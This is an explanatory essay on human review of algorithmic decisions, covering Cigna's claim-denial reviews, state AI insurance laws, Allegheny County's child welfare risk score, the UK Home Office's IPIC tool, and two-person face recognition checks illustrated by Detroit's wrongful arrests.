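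Planting errors takes more work than measuring review times. If two independent doctors each spend half an hour on each of the 50 cases, they need 50 hours in total, half the time Cigna's doctors reportedly spent on all 300,000 denials. Someone also has to write the cases and replace them before reviewers recognise them. For an insurer whose doctors already read every file, the extra work would be fairly small.

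The effect on staff is harder to predict. Planted cases might keep reviewers alert, or make them feel their employer is trying to trap them. If the results affect pay, reviewers have a reason to look for signs of a fake, such as an odd patient history, or to reverse more denials to be safe. It seems wiser to tell staff about the tests and use the first results to fix screens and workloads. A doctor who signs 60,000 denials a month would hardly notice 50 planted ones, but one who reads only 500 files a month might become unusually suspicious, like the bank's analysts.

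The most serious danger is that a planted case affects a real patient. If a reviewer misses the error, the system might send a denial letter or change a payment record. Altering a real patient's claim is therefore much riskier than inventing a patient. The insurer could also mark planted cases in a field that is hidden from reviewers but readable by the payment software, and check each day that it has removed them all. Even so, planted cases take reviewers' time away from real ones. That matters more when a patient is waiting for approval for an operation than under PxDx, where the treatment has already taken place.

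Re-examining real denials avoids most of this danger. Independent doctors could read the full medical files for a random sample of 200 denials. If they find that 20 were wrong, about 10% of the denials that passed review were wrong, and the insurer can pay those 20 claims. The sample alone doesn't give the detection rate, because it leaves out the wrong denials that medical directors caught. To estimate that rate, the insurer would also have to sample the denials that the directors reversed.

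### Rules on who may deny care

Congress has not passed significant legislation on AI in healthcare, according to Holland & Knight (2026), so most of the new rules come from the states. California law already let only licensed physicians and competent licensed health professionals deny care as medically unnecessary, and the Cigna plaintiffs rely on that rule. SB 1120, in force since January 2025, adds requirements for the software.

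SB 1120 reserves the final decision for a qualified reviewer and requires software to use the patient's own medical history and circumstances, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). A tool that compares only two codes would have difficulty meeting that requirement. The law also covers algorithms and similar tools, so an insurer would gain little by arguing that its software is not AI. According to the California Department of Insurance's *Use of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms and Other Software Tools in Utilization Management* (2025), the rules apply to reviews before, during and after care, so they would cover a process like PxDx.

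Fenwick's *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review* lists requirements for disclosure and for audits or compliance reviews. The California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024) also requires insurers to review a tool's performance and outcomes periodically, but it sets no maximum error rate and does not require a test of the reviewers.

Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas passed laws on AI in insurance decisions in 2025, according to Mondaq's *State Legislatures Consider Oversight of Artificial Intelligence in Health Insurance Decisions* (2026). Becker's Payer Issues' *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* (2026) lists seven more passed in 2026.

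The laws differ in how much they require of the reviewer. Nebraska's law prohibits insurers from basing coverage decisions solely on an AI algorithm, according to another Mondaq article. An insurer might argue that a doctor's click satisfies this rule. Iowa requires a qualified reviewer or clinical peer to make the denial. According to the National Law Review, the clinic must also receive a written explanation and a statement of the reviewer's qualifications, although the patient does not receive that statement.

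Several states also require attention to the individual patient. Alabama expects decisions to reflect each patient's clinical circumstances. Washington allows only licensed professionals to deny care as medically unnecessary and requires AI systems to take individual patient data into account.

Utah's law, which takes effect in January 2027, comes closest to describing what Cigna's doctors allegedly failed to do. According to PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions*, reviewers must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on a recommendation from another source. But this duty applies to authorisation before treatment, so it would not cover PxDx. Indiana does regulate one kind of payment decision after treatment, barring insurers from using AI as the sole basis for paying a claim at a lower rate than the clinic billed unless a health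 professional has reviewed the claim.

Record requirements also vary by state. A Colorado law requires insurers to disclose their reviewers' qualifications, whether a human must approve a denial, and how they keep audit information. Utah requires insurers to publish approval and denial statistics, and Washington requires annual reports on denials that involved AI, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws*. Iowa has no AI-specific reporting requirement. Denial figures could reveal a sudden rise in denials, but none of these reporting rules requires insurers to measure how many wrong denials their reviewers catch.

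Private companies also use AI to help screen requests for certain services under traditional Medicare, through WISeR, a federal programme that began in six states in January 2026. When the agency that runs Medicare announced the programme in June 2025, it promised that licensed clinicians would make the final decision to refuse a request. But the companies receive a share of the money that refusals save, so they have a reason to prefer clinicians who refuse quickly and often. The promise includes no minimum review time and no test of whether the clinicians catch mistakes, so refusals signed at the speed reported at Cigna could arguably still satisfy it.

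## Overriding a risk score: Allegheny County and the UK Home Office

Cigna's doctors could reportedly sign a batch of denials in seconds, but would have had to open a file to disagree with even one. Some organisations' rules also make it harder to reject a software recommendation than to accept it. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare staff need a supervisor's approval and a documented reason to drop a report that software rates as very high risk. In the UK, immigration officials must explain why they reject a recommendation from a Home Office tool, but not why they accept one, according to documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained.

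### From a phone call to an investigation

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) in August 2016. This statistical model helps hotline staff decide which reports about children to investigate. The county still uses it, according to the Department of Human Services (DHS) web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes the third version as the most recent. Staff make more than 80 intake decisions a day, according to Allegheny County DHS (2024), which also lists Los Angeles County and three Colorado counties among the places with similar tools. Oregon stopped using its own tool over concerns about its effect on Black families.

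State law requires the county to investigate every report of abuse as the law defines it, so the score makes no difference to those. The remaining reports mostly allege neglect, and staff decide which of them to investigate:

1. A call screener takes the report and looks up the family in the county's linked records, which cover past child welfare cases, arrests and other contact with public services.
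2. The screener assesses the child's safety and runs the tool.
3. For each child in the home, the tool estimates the chance that a court will order the child's removal within two years if the county investigates. It converts the estimates to scores from 1 to 20 and keeps only the highest.
4. If that score is above 17 and at least one child is 16 or under, the screen shows a "High Risk Protocol" message and the default becomes an investigation. A low score in a home without young children produces a message recommending no investigation. In all other cases the screener sees the number, and there is no default.
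5. The screener sends the report and a recommendation to a supervisor, who makes the final decision.
6. If the supervisor chooses an investigation, a different caseworker visits the family and has 60 days to finish.

| Person | Can see | Can change or decide |
|---|---|---|
| Call screener | The caller's account, the county's records, the score or message | Writes the report and recommends a decision |
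| Supervisor | The report, the score or message | Corrects the report, asks for missing information, makes the final decision, overrides the high-risk default |
| Investigator | What the visit and interviews turn up, but not the score | Decides with a supervisor whether to open a case |

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) report in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* that the supervisor may override the high-risk default only after documenting and reviewing the reasons. No supervisor override is needed to go against the low-risk message. The county has made it harder to skip an investigation than to start one, presumably because it considers missing a child in danger worse than investigating a family unnecessarily.

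Keeping the score from investigators also gives researchers a partly independent check on the screening, because investigators decide whether to open a case based on the evidence from the visit.

### When the scores were wrong

For roughly the first year and a half, a fault made some scores wrong. Database queries sometimes returned zero where the true value was higher, so a parent with several earlier reports could appear to have none. The county later disclosed the problem, which let researchers study how staff responded to faulty scores without deliberately putting any child at risk.

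De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with those shown on screen. They studied 11,802 reports from August 2016 to December 2017 in which staff saw a score and had a choice. The first version of the tool, then in use, also predicted whether someone would report the child again, and the high-risk default was called "mandatory screen-in".

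Staff investigated 66% of all reports that carried the mandatory flag and 57% of those flagged only because of the fault. They were better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Investigators then accepted more than half of the families whose scores were too low for services, compared with 15% of the others, so the extra investigations seem to have been worthwhile. There was no such clear pattern for scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

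The 57% figure is uncertain. The same researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), reanalysed the period in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a paper with nearly the same title, and counted only 41 wrongly flagged reports. With a sample that small, the 95% margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, so the difference between 57% and 66% could easily be chance.

The later paper also compares wrongly flagged reports with similar reports that had no flag. The odds of an investigation were about 2.4 times as high with the flag (p = 0.02, above the researchers' threshold of 0.01). Investigators also seemed less likely to find a reason to act on the wrongly flagged reports. Fogliato and colleagues take this as a hint that the need for a supervisor's approval pushed staff into some unnecessary investigations. This is consistent with the first result, since staff may override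 wrong flags more often than right ones and still investigate more families than they would have without the flags.

In both papers, a "wrong" score is a displayed score that differed from the one the model would have produced with correct data. A correctly calculated score can still be wrong about a child. The fault hid past contact with the authorities, so it probably affected families with a long history of such contact more than others. A screener may also have responded to an alarming phone call without suspecting that the score was wrong.

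De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff coped fairly well because they could still open the original records, which were correct, and had learned to read them before the tool existed. That experience is presumably becoming rarer, since nobody who joined after August 2016 has done the job without a score. Repeating the study with these newer staff would be useful, but it would need another fault or a set of planted test cases.

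Staff corrected many individual cases, but the fault lasted for more than a year. The rule on written reasons may have contributed. It applied to supervisors who overrode a mandatory flag, but most of the successful corrections were decisions to investigate a family despite a low score. If staff had also had to write a sentence explaining those decisions, someone reading a month's worth might have noticed how many mentioned a history that the score had missed.

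### Discretion and the racial gap

Cheng and colleagues compared staff decisions between August 2016 and May 2018 with what the tool would have done alone, assuming it would have sent every child with a score of 15 or more for investigation. Their data held 51,750 records, each for one child in one report. The tool alone would have sent 71% of Black children and 51% of white children for investigation, a gap of 20 percentage points. When staff made the decisions using the tool, the gap was 9 points.

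The county then sent the researchers better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities*, ran the numbers again on 35,697 records. The main result held:

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Staff with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
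| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |

The last row matters because the county never planned to let the tool decide alone. The gap in decisions was almost the same before staff had a score. The study is therefore good evidence against removing the staff, but weak evidence that adding the tool made decisions more equal.

A smaller gap also doesn't prove good judgement. If staff had followed the tool for a random half of the children and tossed a coin for the rest, the gap would still have fallen to about 9 points. The better evidence of judgement comes from the 13 screeners and supervisors the researchers observed and interviewed, who described weighing everything they knew about a family and adjusting for what the tool left out. Some of the gap may also reflect real differences in need, in which case closing it completely would leave some children without help.

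Rittenhouse and colleagues reach a nearly opposite conclusion about discretion. They compared 79,725 neglect reports from before and after the tool's introduction, up to September 2019. Before the tool, reports involving Black children were 10.9 percentage points more likely to lead to an investigation, and the tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points. Among the highest-scoring reports, it reduced the gap by 6.0 points, about 65% of the original gap for those reports. They attribute much of the reduction to the high-risk default because it leaves less room for individual bias. The paper discloses that two of its three authors built the tool and still work with the county. Fogliato and colleagues, who studied a shorter period with a different method, found no change in the gap.

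Both accounts can be right. A default may limit inconsistent decisions by staff at the top of the scale, while staff limit the tool's influence elsewhere. This would fit the findings of Wildeman (2026), *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, which studied verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores, ignored those in the middle, and seldom changed a decision to match the score.

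### The cases nobody investigated

None of this shows whether staff or the tool made better decisions. Cheng and colleagues counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the child left home within two years or someone reported the child again within two months. They counted a decision not to investigate as accurate if neither happened.

The county's decision whether to investigate a report affects the outcome used to judge that decision, and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. If the county drops a report about a neglected child and nobody reports the child again, the decision counts as correct. If the county investigates and the visit leads to help that keeps the family together, the decision may count as a mistake.

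In the first analysis, the tool alone was more accurate than staff, by 51.0% to 46.5%. Correcting the data reversed this result, with staff ahead by 50.4% to 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues withdrew any conclusion about which was better, and added that staff aren't trying to predict the same outcomes as the tool.

For the same reason, nobody can calculate a detection rate for Allegheny's supervisors. A bank can ask an analyst to re-examine a random sample of refusals with little burden on the applicants, but a county that investigated a random sample of dropped reports would be sending officials into the homes of families it had no particular reason to suspect.

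One way around this is to use an outcome that someone else records. In *Better Together?* (2025), Rittenhouse and colleagues report a field experiment that randomized staff access to a risk score in another child protection agency. They found that access reduced the number of children who went to hospital with injuries. Hospitals treat injured children whether or not the agency investigated, so this measure avoids much of the problem. Access also reduced the racial gap in investigations among low-risk children, although Black children made up only 4% of those in contact with the agency. That agency's score had no default, so the experiment can't show whether Allegheny's override rule helps.

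### A British tool for choosing immigration cases

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest which case an official should look at next and what action to consider. The Home Office, as quoted by the ICO, says each "business rule" in the tool includes or excludes records that meet certain conditions.

The Home Office says the tool saves staff from searching for the next record and leaves them more time for casework. It describes the output as an action "to be considered", which implies that an official still decides. It has refused to release some details, arguing that people could use them to manipulate the system. The ICO (2024), which enforces freedom of information law, ruled that the Home Office could withhold parts of the rules to protect immigration controls.

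Most public information about the Home Office tool comes from a year of information requests by Privacy International. According to the group's *Automating the hostile environment*, training materials mention recommendations about deportation, bail conditions and the scheme under which EU citizens can stay in the UK after Brexit. The tool draws on data that can include a person's health and, if they wear an electronic tag, their location. Officials have to give an explanation when they reject a recommendation, but not when they accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

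Privacy International rejects the argument about manipulation because knowing what kinds of recommendation exist would not tell anyone how to get a favourable one. This reasoning seems right for a list of decision types, but it is less convincing for the exact conditions in a rule, which a person might be able to meet on paper.

In August 2025 the group complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second tool, which deals with electronic monitoring. Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* alleges that migrants appear to face automated decisions without adequate human review. Computer Weekly reported that the Home Office could face a ban on using the tools in this way.

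The manuals and training guide describe how the Home Office set up the screen. They are weaker evidence of how officials behave, and a conscientious official can reject a bad recommendation despite the extra typing. But Privacy International's worry about targets and backlogs is reasonable. If an official has 60 cases to clear in a day and a rejection takes three minutes longer than an acceptance, rejecting the recommendation in 20 of them adds an hour of work.

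The longer window for changing a rejection is perhaps more troubling. There may be an innocent explanation, such as that an accepted case moves on to the next stage, but officials still have more time to reverse a rejection of the tool's recommendation than an acceptance.

### Who should have to give a reason

A written reason gives courts and auditors evidence, and having to write one makes people pause before overriding a risk score on a hunch. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who had to answer for their decisions showed less automation bias.

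Requiring officials to give a reason only when they reject the output reduces errors if it discourages more wrong overrides than right ones. Suppose officials would otherwise make 100 overrides, of which 60 are right and 40 are wrong. If the requirement discourages 12 of the wrong ones and 6 of the right ones, there are 6 fewer errors. If it discourages 8 wrong ones and 12 right ones, there are 4 more. The second outcome could well happen if, as Sterz and colleagues suspect, some reviewers accept a doubtful output because they can't explain well why they disagree. The requirement may also fail to deter careless officials, who can give a stock reason. Wildeman's caseworkers often explained their disagreement by saying that the algorithm put too much weight on the past. That may have been true each time, but the same reason could be given for almost any family with a history.

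The alternatives differ a good deal in how much of officials' time they take. In the table's example, officials receive 100 recommendations, accept 80, reject 20, and spend three minutes on each reason they give.

| Rule | Total writing time | Extra writing for a rejection | What an auditor can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons for rejections only | 60 minutes | 3 minutes | Why officials disagreed |
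| Reasons for both | 300 minutes | None | Why officials agreed or disagreed, in every case |
| Reasons for neither | None | None | Only the decisions |
| Reasons for a random 10% of both | About 30 minutes | None on average | Reasons for about 8 acceptances and 2 rejections |

Requiring no reasons for either accepting or rejecting a recommendation removes the imbalance, but it leaves an organisation, like Uber, unable to prove that anyone thought about a case. Requiring reasons for both produces the fullest record, but five hours of writing for every 100 cases is a lot, and tired officials will start pasting "I agree with the recommendation". A better form would ask the same specific question either way, such as which fact in the file mattered most and where it appears.

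Unlike the one-sided rule, random sampling produces reasons for acceptances, where any uncaught errors are, and it takes half as long. If the software tells officials before they decide that they will have to give a reason, they will take more care over those cases than over the rest. If it asks afterwards, they can't avoid the question by changing their decision, but they may give a reason they thought of only after deciding. Asking afterwards seems better, provided officials know that any case might be chosen. The main drawback of sampling is that 90% of the people affected would have no reason on file, which is hard to defend if the decision is a deportation.

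Equal paperwork wouldn't make the two choices equally easy, either. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed child welfare workers for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022) and found that organisational pressure also affected how the workers used the score. Having a manager question every rejection will affect an official more than having to fill in an extra text box.

The Allegheny studies can't separate the effect of the written reason from that of the supervisor's approval, because the county introduced them together. The Home Office could test the effect of written reasons more directly by requiring a randomly chosen half of its officials to give a reason whether they accept or override the tool's output. The other half would keep the present screen, and the Home Office would compare how many planted errors each group catches.

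Until someone runs such a test, it makes more sense to require reasons for decisions that could harm someone than for decisions that disagree with the tool. An immigration official would then have to explain any decision to detain or deport, whether or not IPIC had recommended it, and could decline to act with less paperwork. Allegheny's rule partly follows this approach, since it requires a reason for not investigating when a child may be in danger. The approach is harder to apply there because an unnecessary investigation also harms a family, and the county doesn't require a comparable explanation for starting one.

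## Face recognition: requiring two people to confirm a match

The EU AI Act requires at least two people to confirm a face recognition match before anyone acts on it, a minimum it does not set for other systems. In Allegheny County, by comparison, a single supervisor can override a high-risk score. Review by two people does not always prevent mistakes, however. In Detroit, two people approved a match that led police to arrest the wrong man.

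Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other physical traits with a database. It can happen live, as when a camera picks a wanted person out of a crowd, or afterwards, as when police search a collection of mugshots for a face from a shop's security video. Unlocking a phone with your face doesn't count, because the phone only checks whether you are its owner.

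The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024), a court filing by a campaign group, explains how a police face recognition search works. Software turns the face in the "probe image", the photo police want to identify, into a numerical map, compares it with maps of stored photos, and lists the most similar people, each with a similarity score. The right person may be anywhere on the list or missing from it. If the suspect has no photo in the database, every candidate is wrong.

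### What the AI Act requires

Under Article 14(5) of the European Commission's consolidated text, a deployer may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

The two-person rule has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The exemption has to come from a law, so a police chief can't waive the rule because of a staff shortage. But the bodies that a law can exempt are the ones most likely to detain someone after a wrong match.

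Exempt police forces would still have other duties when they search recorded images. Article 26(10), as the European Commission reproduces it, bars them from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on a match, and they must document each search in the police file. They also need authorisation from a court or a similar authority to look for a particular suspect, but not for the initial identification of a potential suspect from facts directly linked to the offence. That exception probably covers identifying a thief seen on video.

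Article 12(3), also on the European Commission's site, lists what the system must be able to log:

- when each use started and ended
- the database it searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the identity of the people who verified the result

An investigator could use this log to find out who approved a match, but not whether one reviewer had seen the other's answer, how long each reviewer looked at the match, or whether anyone disagreed.

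The strength of this check depends heavily on how regulators interpret "separately". Two officers who each click "confirm" at the same screen have arguably verified the match separately, though one may simply have trusted the other. The draft European standard on oversight may settle this. DIN's contents list has headings on technically preventing "unreviewed identification outputs" and on mechanisms to keep reviewers independent. Software that withholds a match until both reviewers have answered would be more reliable than an instruction to wait. The draft logging standard has a clause on recording the people involved in review.

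### Two approvals and a wrongful arrest

In October 2018 someone stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. According to the police department's *Facial Recognition Technology Policy Review* (2024), an investigator requested a face search in March 2019 using the shop's video. Detroit had no trained examiner on duty that day, so its crime intelligence unit forwarded the request to the Michigan State Police.

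Jennifer Coulson, the state examiner who ran the search, described it under oath in the *Videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023). An algorithm from the company Rank One returned 243 candidates, with a driving licence photo of Robert Williams in ninth place. An algorithm from NEC also returned 243 candidates, but Williams was not among them. A search of the FBI's database returned nothing. Coulson compared features such as the nose, lips and ears, and chose Williams. She knew he was missing from NEC's list but did nothing with that information, and no protocol required her to check whether his other photos matched.

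Coulson then emailed her report to her supervisor's supervisor for peer review. The reviewer agreed that Williams was a good lead without receiving the lists of candidates or Coulson's separate record of the comparison.

The Michigan State Police says in its *FR Frequently Asked Questions* that trained examiners review every lead before its release. It also argues that its tools never produce a "false positive" match, because it sends investigators only leads, never positive identifications. That is true only because the agency labels its results as leads. The lead still named the wrong man, and the detective who took over the case put his photo in a lineup.

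The witness, a security officer who had watched the video but had not been in the shop during the theft, picked Williams. Police arrested Williams in January 2020 and released him on bond the next day. After watching a recording of the interview, the detective concluded that Williams was not the man in the video, and prosecutors dropped the case.

The examiner, her reviewer and the security officer had all nominally identified Williams, but the reviewer and the officer saw his photo only because the examiner had chosen it from a list of lookalikes.

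The policy review concludes that Detroit's later policy would have prevented Williams's arrest. That is probably right, but mainly because the policy limits searches to certain violent crimes and first-degree home invasions, which excludes a theft of watches. The policy also requires a second examiner, but the match that led to the arrest had already passed a peer review.

### A second case under the new policy

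Detroit adopted its policy in September 2019. In February 2023 its police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed. Software had matched her to petrol station video, and the victim then chose her photo from a lineup. An analyst described the review process in court papers two months later. If analysts followed that process in her case, two analysts and a supervisor had approved the match.

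Michigan Public (2023) reported that James White, then the police chief, blamed investigative lapses and not the software. His explanation has some merit, since the department's rules treated a match only as a lead. But the ACLU points out that the lineup was a poor way to check the match. An algorithm had selected Woodruff because she looked like the suspect, while officers had picked the other five photos by hand. A witness who chooses the photo that looks most like the suspect will tend to repeat the algorithm's mistake.

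A federal judge dismissed Woodruff's lawsuit in August 2025. The Independent reports that the judge called the arrest troubling but found that Woodruff's lawyer had not shown the officer lacked probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. In November 2026 a Kentucky judge let a claim proceed against a detective accused of relying on a match alone. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that the judge ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The cases differ in other ways, but a lineup can apparently help an officer in court even if it adds little independent evidence.

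### How much a second reviewer helps

Suppose the software offers a false candidate, and each of two reviewers wrongly confirms it with probability p. If their errors are unrelated, both confirm it with probability p². More generally, the probability is

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

where r is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if one reviewer's mistake tells you nothing about the other's, and 1 if they always make the same mistakes.

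The formula follows from scoring each reviewer 1 for a wrong confirmation and 0 otherwise. The product of the two scores is 1 only when both reviewers are wrong, so its average is the probability of a joint error. That average equals the product of the two individual averages, p × p, plus the covariance of the scores. Each score has variance p × (1 − p), so the covariance is r × p × (1 − p).

If each reviewer's chance of confirming a false match (p) is 30%, both will confirm it 9% of the time when their errors are independent and 19.5% of the time when their errors have a correlation (r) of 0.5. Once one reviewer has confirmed a false match, the chance that the other does too is 30% in the first case and 65% in the second.

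Correlation also makes a third approval less useful. The correlation r between each pair of reviewers doesn't fully determine how three will decide, so the table uses a simple model in which all the reviewers reach the same verdict in a share r of cases and decide independently in the rest.

| Correlation r | One reviewer confirms | Two confirm | Three confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 9% | 2.7% |
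| 0.25 | 30% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 19.5% | 16.4% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |

At r = 0.5, adding a third person prevents only about three more errors per 100 false candidates. Making the first two people's judgments more independent of each other would prevent more errors than that.

Several things raise r. Two reviewers looking at the same blurred image lack the same details. Reviewers with the same training may rely on the same features and overlook the same differences. On a shared screen, both see the software's ranking. Coulson testified that a similarity score appeared directly below each photo. People also tend to find faces of other races harder to tell apart, so two reviewers may share that weakness. In 2023, 97 of Detroit's 102 probe images showed Black people.

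Seeing a colleague's verdict is probably the easiest of these causes to remove. The first examiner also affects which cases the second reviewer sees. The first examiner searches a long list and passes on the candidate who looks most like the suspect, so a false candidate who reaches the second reviewer is harder to reject than an average one.

Long lists make this worse. Coulson said she typically compares about 25 candidates if the probe image is clear and up to 150 if it is poor. If the real suspect is not in the database and the examiner has a 2% chance of wrongly accepting each candidate, the chance of accepting at least one of 25 is 1 − 0.98²⁵, or about 40%. For 150 candidates, it is about 95%. The 95% figure is too high in practice, because candidates far down the list look less like the suspect, but an examiner working from a poor image still has more chances to make a mistake.

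Requiring two confirmations also loses some correct matches. If each reviewer wrongly rejects a true match 10% of the time, at least one of them rejects it 19% of the time when their errors are uncorrelated (r = 0) and 14.5% of the time when r = 0.5. In a murder case, this could mean losing an important lead. A police force could lose fewer correct matches by sending disagreements to a third examiner, but this would also let some false matches through.

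To measure r, a police force would have to plant false candidates and have both reviewers judge all of them. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 60 of 200 false candidates, including 39 that both confirm. Then p is 0.3, the joint error rate is 0.195, and r is (0.195 − 0.09) / 0.21, or 0.5. The force can't calculate r from ordinary case records if the second reviewer sees only the candidates that the first one accepted.

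### Experiments with pairs

Two reviewers can do better than one, but experiments disagree about when. One reason to add a second reviewer is that comparing unfamiliar faces is hard. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), the psychologist David White and colleagues tested people on lists of candidates that software had drawn from a passport database, and errors were common. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students, while specially trained facial examiners did clearly better. Practice alone may therefore do little to reduce reviewers' errors.

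Dowsett and Burton (2015), in *Unfamiliar Face Matching*, asked people working alone or in pairs to judge whether two photos showed the same person. The pairs were more accurate, mostly because they performed as well as their better member.

In *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka et al., 2000), participants monitored a simulated flight, alone or in crews of two, with an automated aid that sometimes failed. The crews were as likely as individuals to miss problems that the aid had missed and to follow its wrong instructions. Training about automation bias made participants less likely to follow wrong instructions but no less likely to miss problems.

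The results probably differ because both members of each flight crew relied on the same faulty aid. Dowsett and Burton's participants had no computer recommendation to mislead them both, so one person could notice something the other had overlooked. Monitoring a flight is also a different task from comparing faces, so the two experiments alone can't confirm this explanation.

Newer work on faces supports this explanation. Howard and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition*, showed people pairs of faces with an earlier decision about whether the faces matched. The earlier decision shifted people's judgements, whether they believed it came from a computer or a person. A reviewer who receives a colleague's chosen candidate is in much the same position.

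In *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms*, Phillips and colleagues (2018) combined judgements that forensic examiners had made separately. The combined judgements were substantially more accurate than those of individual examiners. Combining one examiner's judgements with the best algorithm's was more accurate than combining two examiners' judgements, perhaps because people and software make different mistakes.

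An algorithm can't provide an independent check on a candidate that it proposed itself, but a different algorithm might. In the Williams case, the state police already had the results of such a check, and Williams was not on the list of candidates from NEC's software. His absence would have been a good reason to send the case to another examiner, although it didn't prove that the match was false, because an algorithm can also miss the right person.

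### The settlement

Detroit settled with Williams for $300,000 in June 2024 (Ed White, Associated Press, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, 2024). The agreement, attached to a federal court's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024), also changed police procedure, and the court can enforce it for four years. The table combines the agreement's rules with a Detroit analyst's testimony in the *Deposition Duces Tecum of Nathan Howell* (2023).

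| Person | Task | What they work from |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Requests a search and confirms having had the training | The case file and probe image |
| Examiner | Rejects unsuitable requests, runs the search and chooses one candidate or none | The full list of candidates |
| Second examiner | Confirms or rejects the choice | The probe image and the chosen candidate |
| Supervisor | Approves or rejects the lead | The lead that both examiners support |
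| Investigator | Looks for independent evidence | The lead report and other sources, such as DNA or phone records |
| Two commanders | Approve or refuse an arrest or warrant request in writing | The lead and the evidence collected since |

The police say their policy includes "three independent sign offs", according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024). Three different people do sign, but Howell testified that the second examiner looks only at the candidate the first one selected. The settlement requires the second examiner to corroborate the lead, but not to review the list of candidates independently.

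The same settlement sets much stricter rules for witness identifications. The officer who presents a photo lineup must not know which person is the suspect, and must show the photos one at a time. Nobody may tell the witness that police used face recognition. The lineup may not include a photo that came from a face search. Before holding a lineup, police need other reliable evidence against the suspect. Police can no longer arrest someone based only on a match and a lineup identification.

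Detroit could apply some of the same precautions by giving the second examiner the full list in random order, without scores, and letting them choose a candidate or none. A lead would go forward only if both examiners chose the same person. Suppose each examiner wrongly picks someone 30% of the time, independently, spreading their wrong choices evenly over five lookalikes. They would agree on the same wrong person in 0.3 × 0.3 / 5, or 1.8%, of searches. If one lookalike resembled the suspect far more than the others did, the figure would be closer to 9%.

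The settlement does give reviewers and courts more information about each match. The police must disclose the original probe image, any changes to it and any features that make it unreliable. They must also disclose the number and dates of the person's other photos in the database, which Coulson could not recall checking for Williams. Prosecutors receive this information whenever they file charges.

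The logging rules are less thorough. Audit logs must include the user's name and unit, the date, the case number and the reason for access, and the police must keep them for at least a year. Williams sued two years after the search, so a log kept only for the minimum period would have been deleted by then. The lead report names both examiners and the supervisor but has only one field for the time of completion, so it can't show how long the second examiner took.

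### Fewer searches

Detroit now uses face recognition much less than it used to. The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from the Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition & License Plate Readers* (2025), and those for 2020 and 2025 come from the local news outlet BridgeDetroit.

| Year | Searches | Searches with a possible match |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 115 | 60% |
| 2023 | 102 | 39% |
| 2024 | 27 | 56% |
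| 2025 | 9 | 11% |

The stricter rules introduced in August 2024, to which the department attributes the decline, can't be the whole explanation. Even if all 27 searches in 2024 took place before August, the yearly rate would be only about 46, less than half the 2023 total. The reaction to Woodruff's arrest may have contributed. In August 2023 the police chief announced a ban on using face recognition images in lineups and a requirement that two captains review warrants (Insurance Journal, 2023).

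Fewer searches mean fewer opportunities for a wrongful arrest, but the figures don't show whether the reviewers have become more accurate. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) counts no searches in violation of policy between January and mid-August 2025, but a search can follow every rule and still produce the wrong person. The department told BridgeDetroit that it has no data on how often searches lead to arrests or convictions. With only one lead in 2025, a year without a wrongful arrest would be weak evidence that reviewers had improved. Even if one lead in ten ended in a wrongful arrest, there would be a 90% chance of seeing none that year.

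The settlement also required an audit of past cases. Auditors had to start from the crime intelligence unit's log of requests, which goes back to February 2017, and find every lead followed by an arrest or a warrant up to August 2023. For each one, they had to record whether independent evidence supported the arrest, and the police had to notify prosecutors if none did. The department told BridgeDetroit in 2026 that it had completed the audit but did not immediately provide a summary of the findings.

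The audit has limits even if the findings become public. Detroit began using the state's system in 2016, before the log starts. The auditors also had to check the evidence behind each arrest, which is different from having new examiners repeat the comparisons. An arrest might have had good or poor supporting evidence whether or not the examiners chose the right face.

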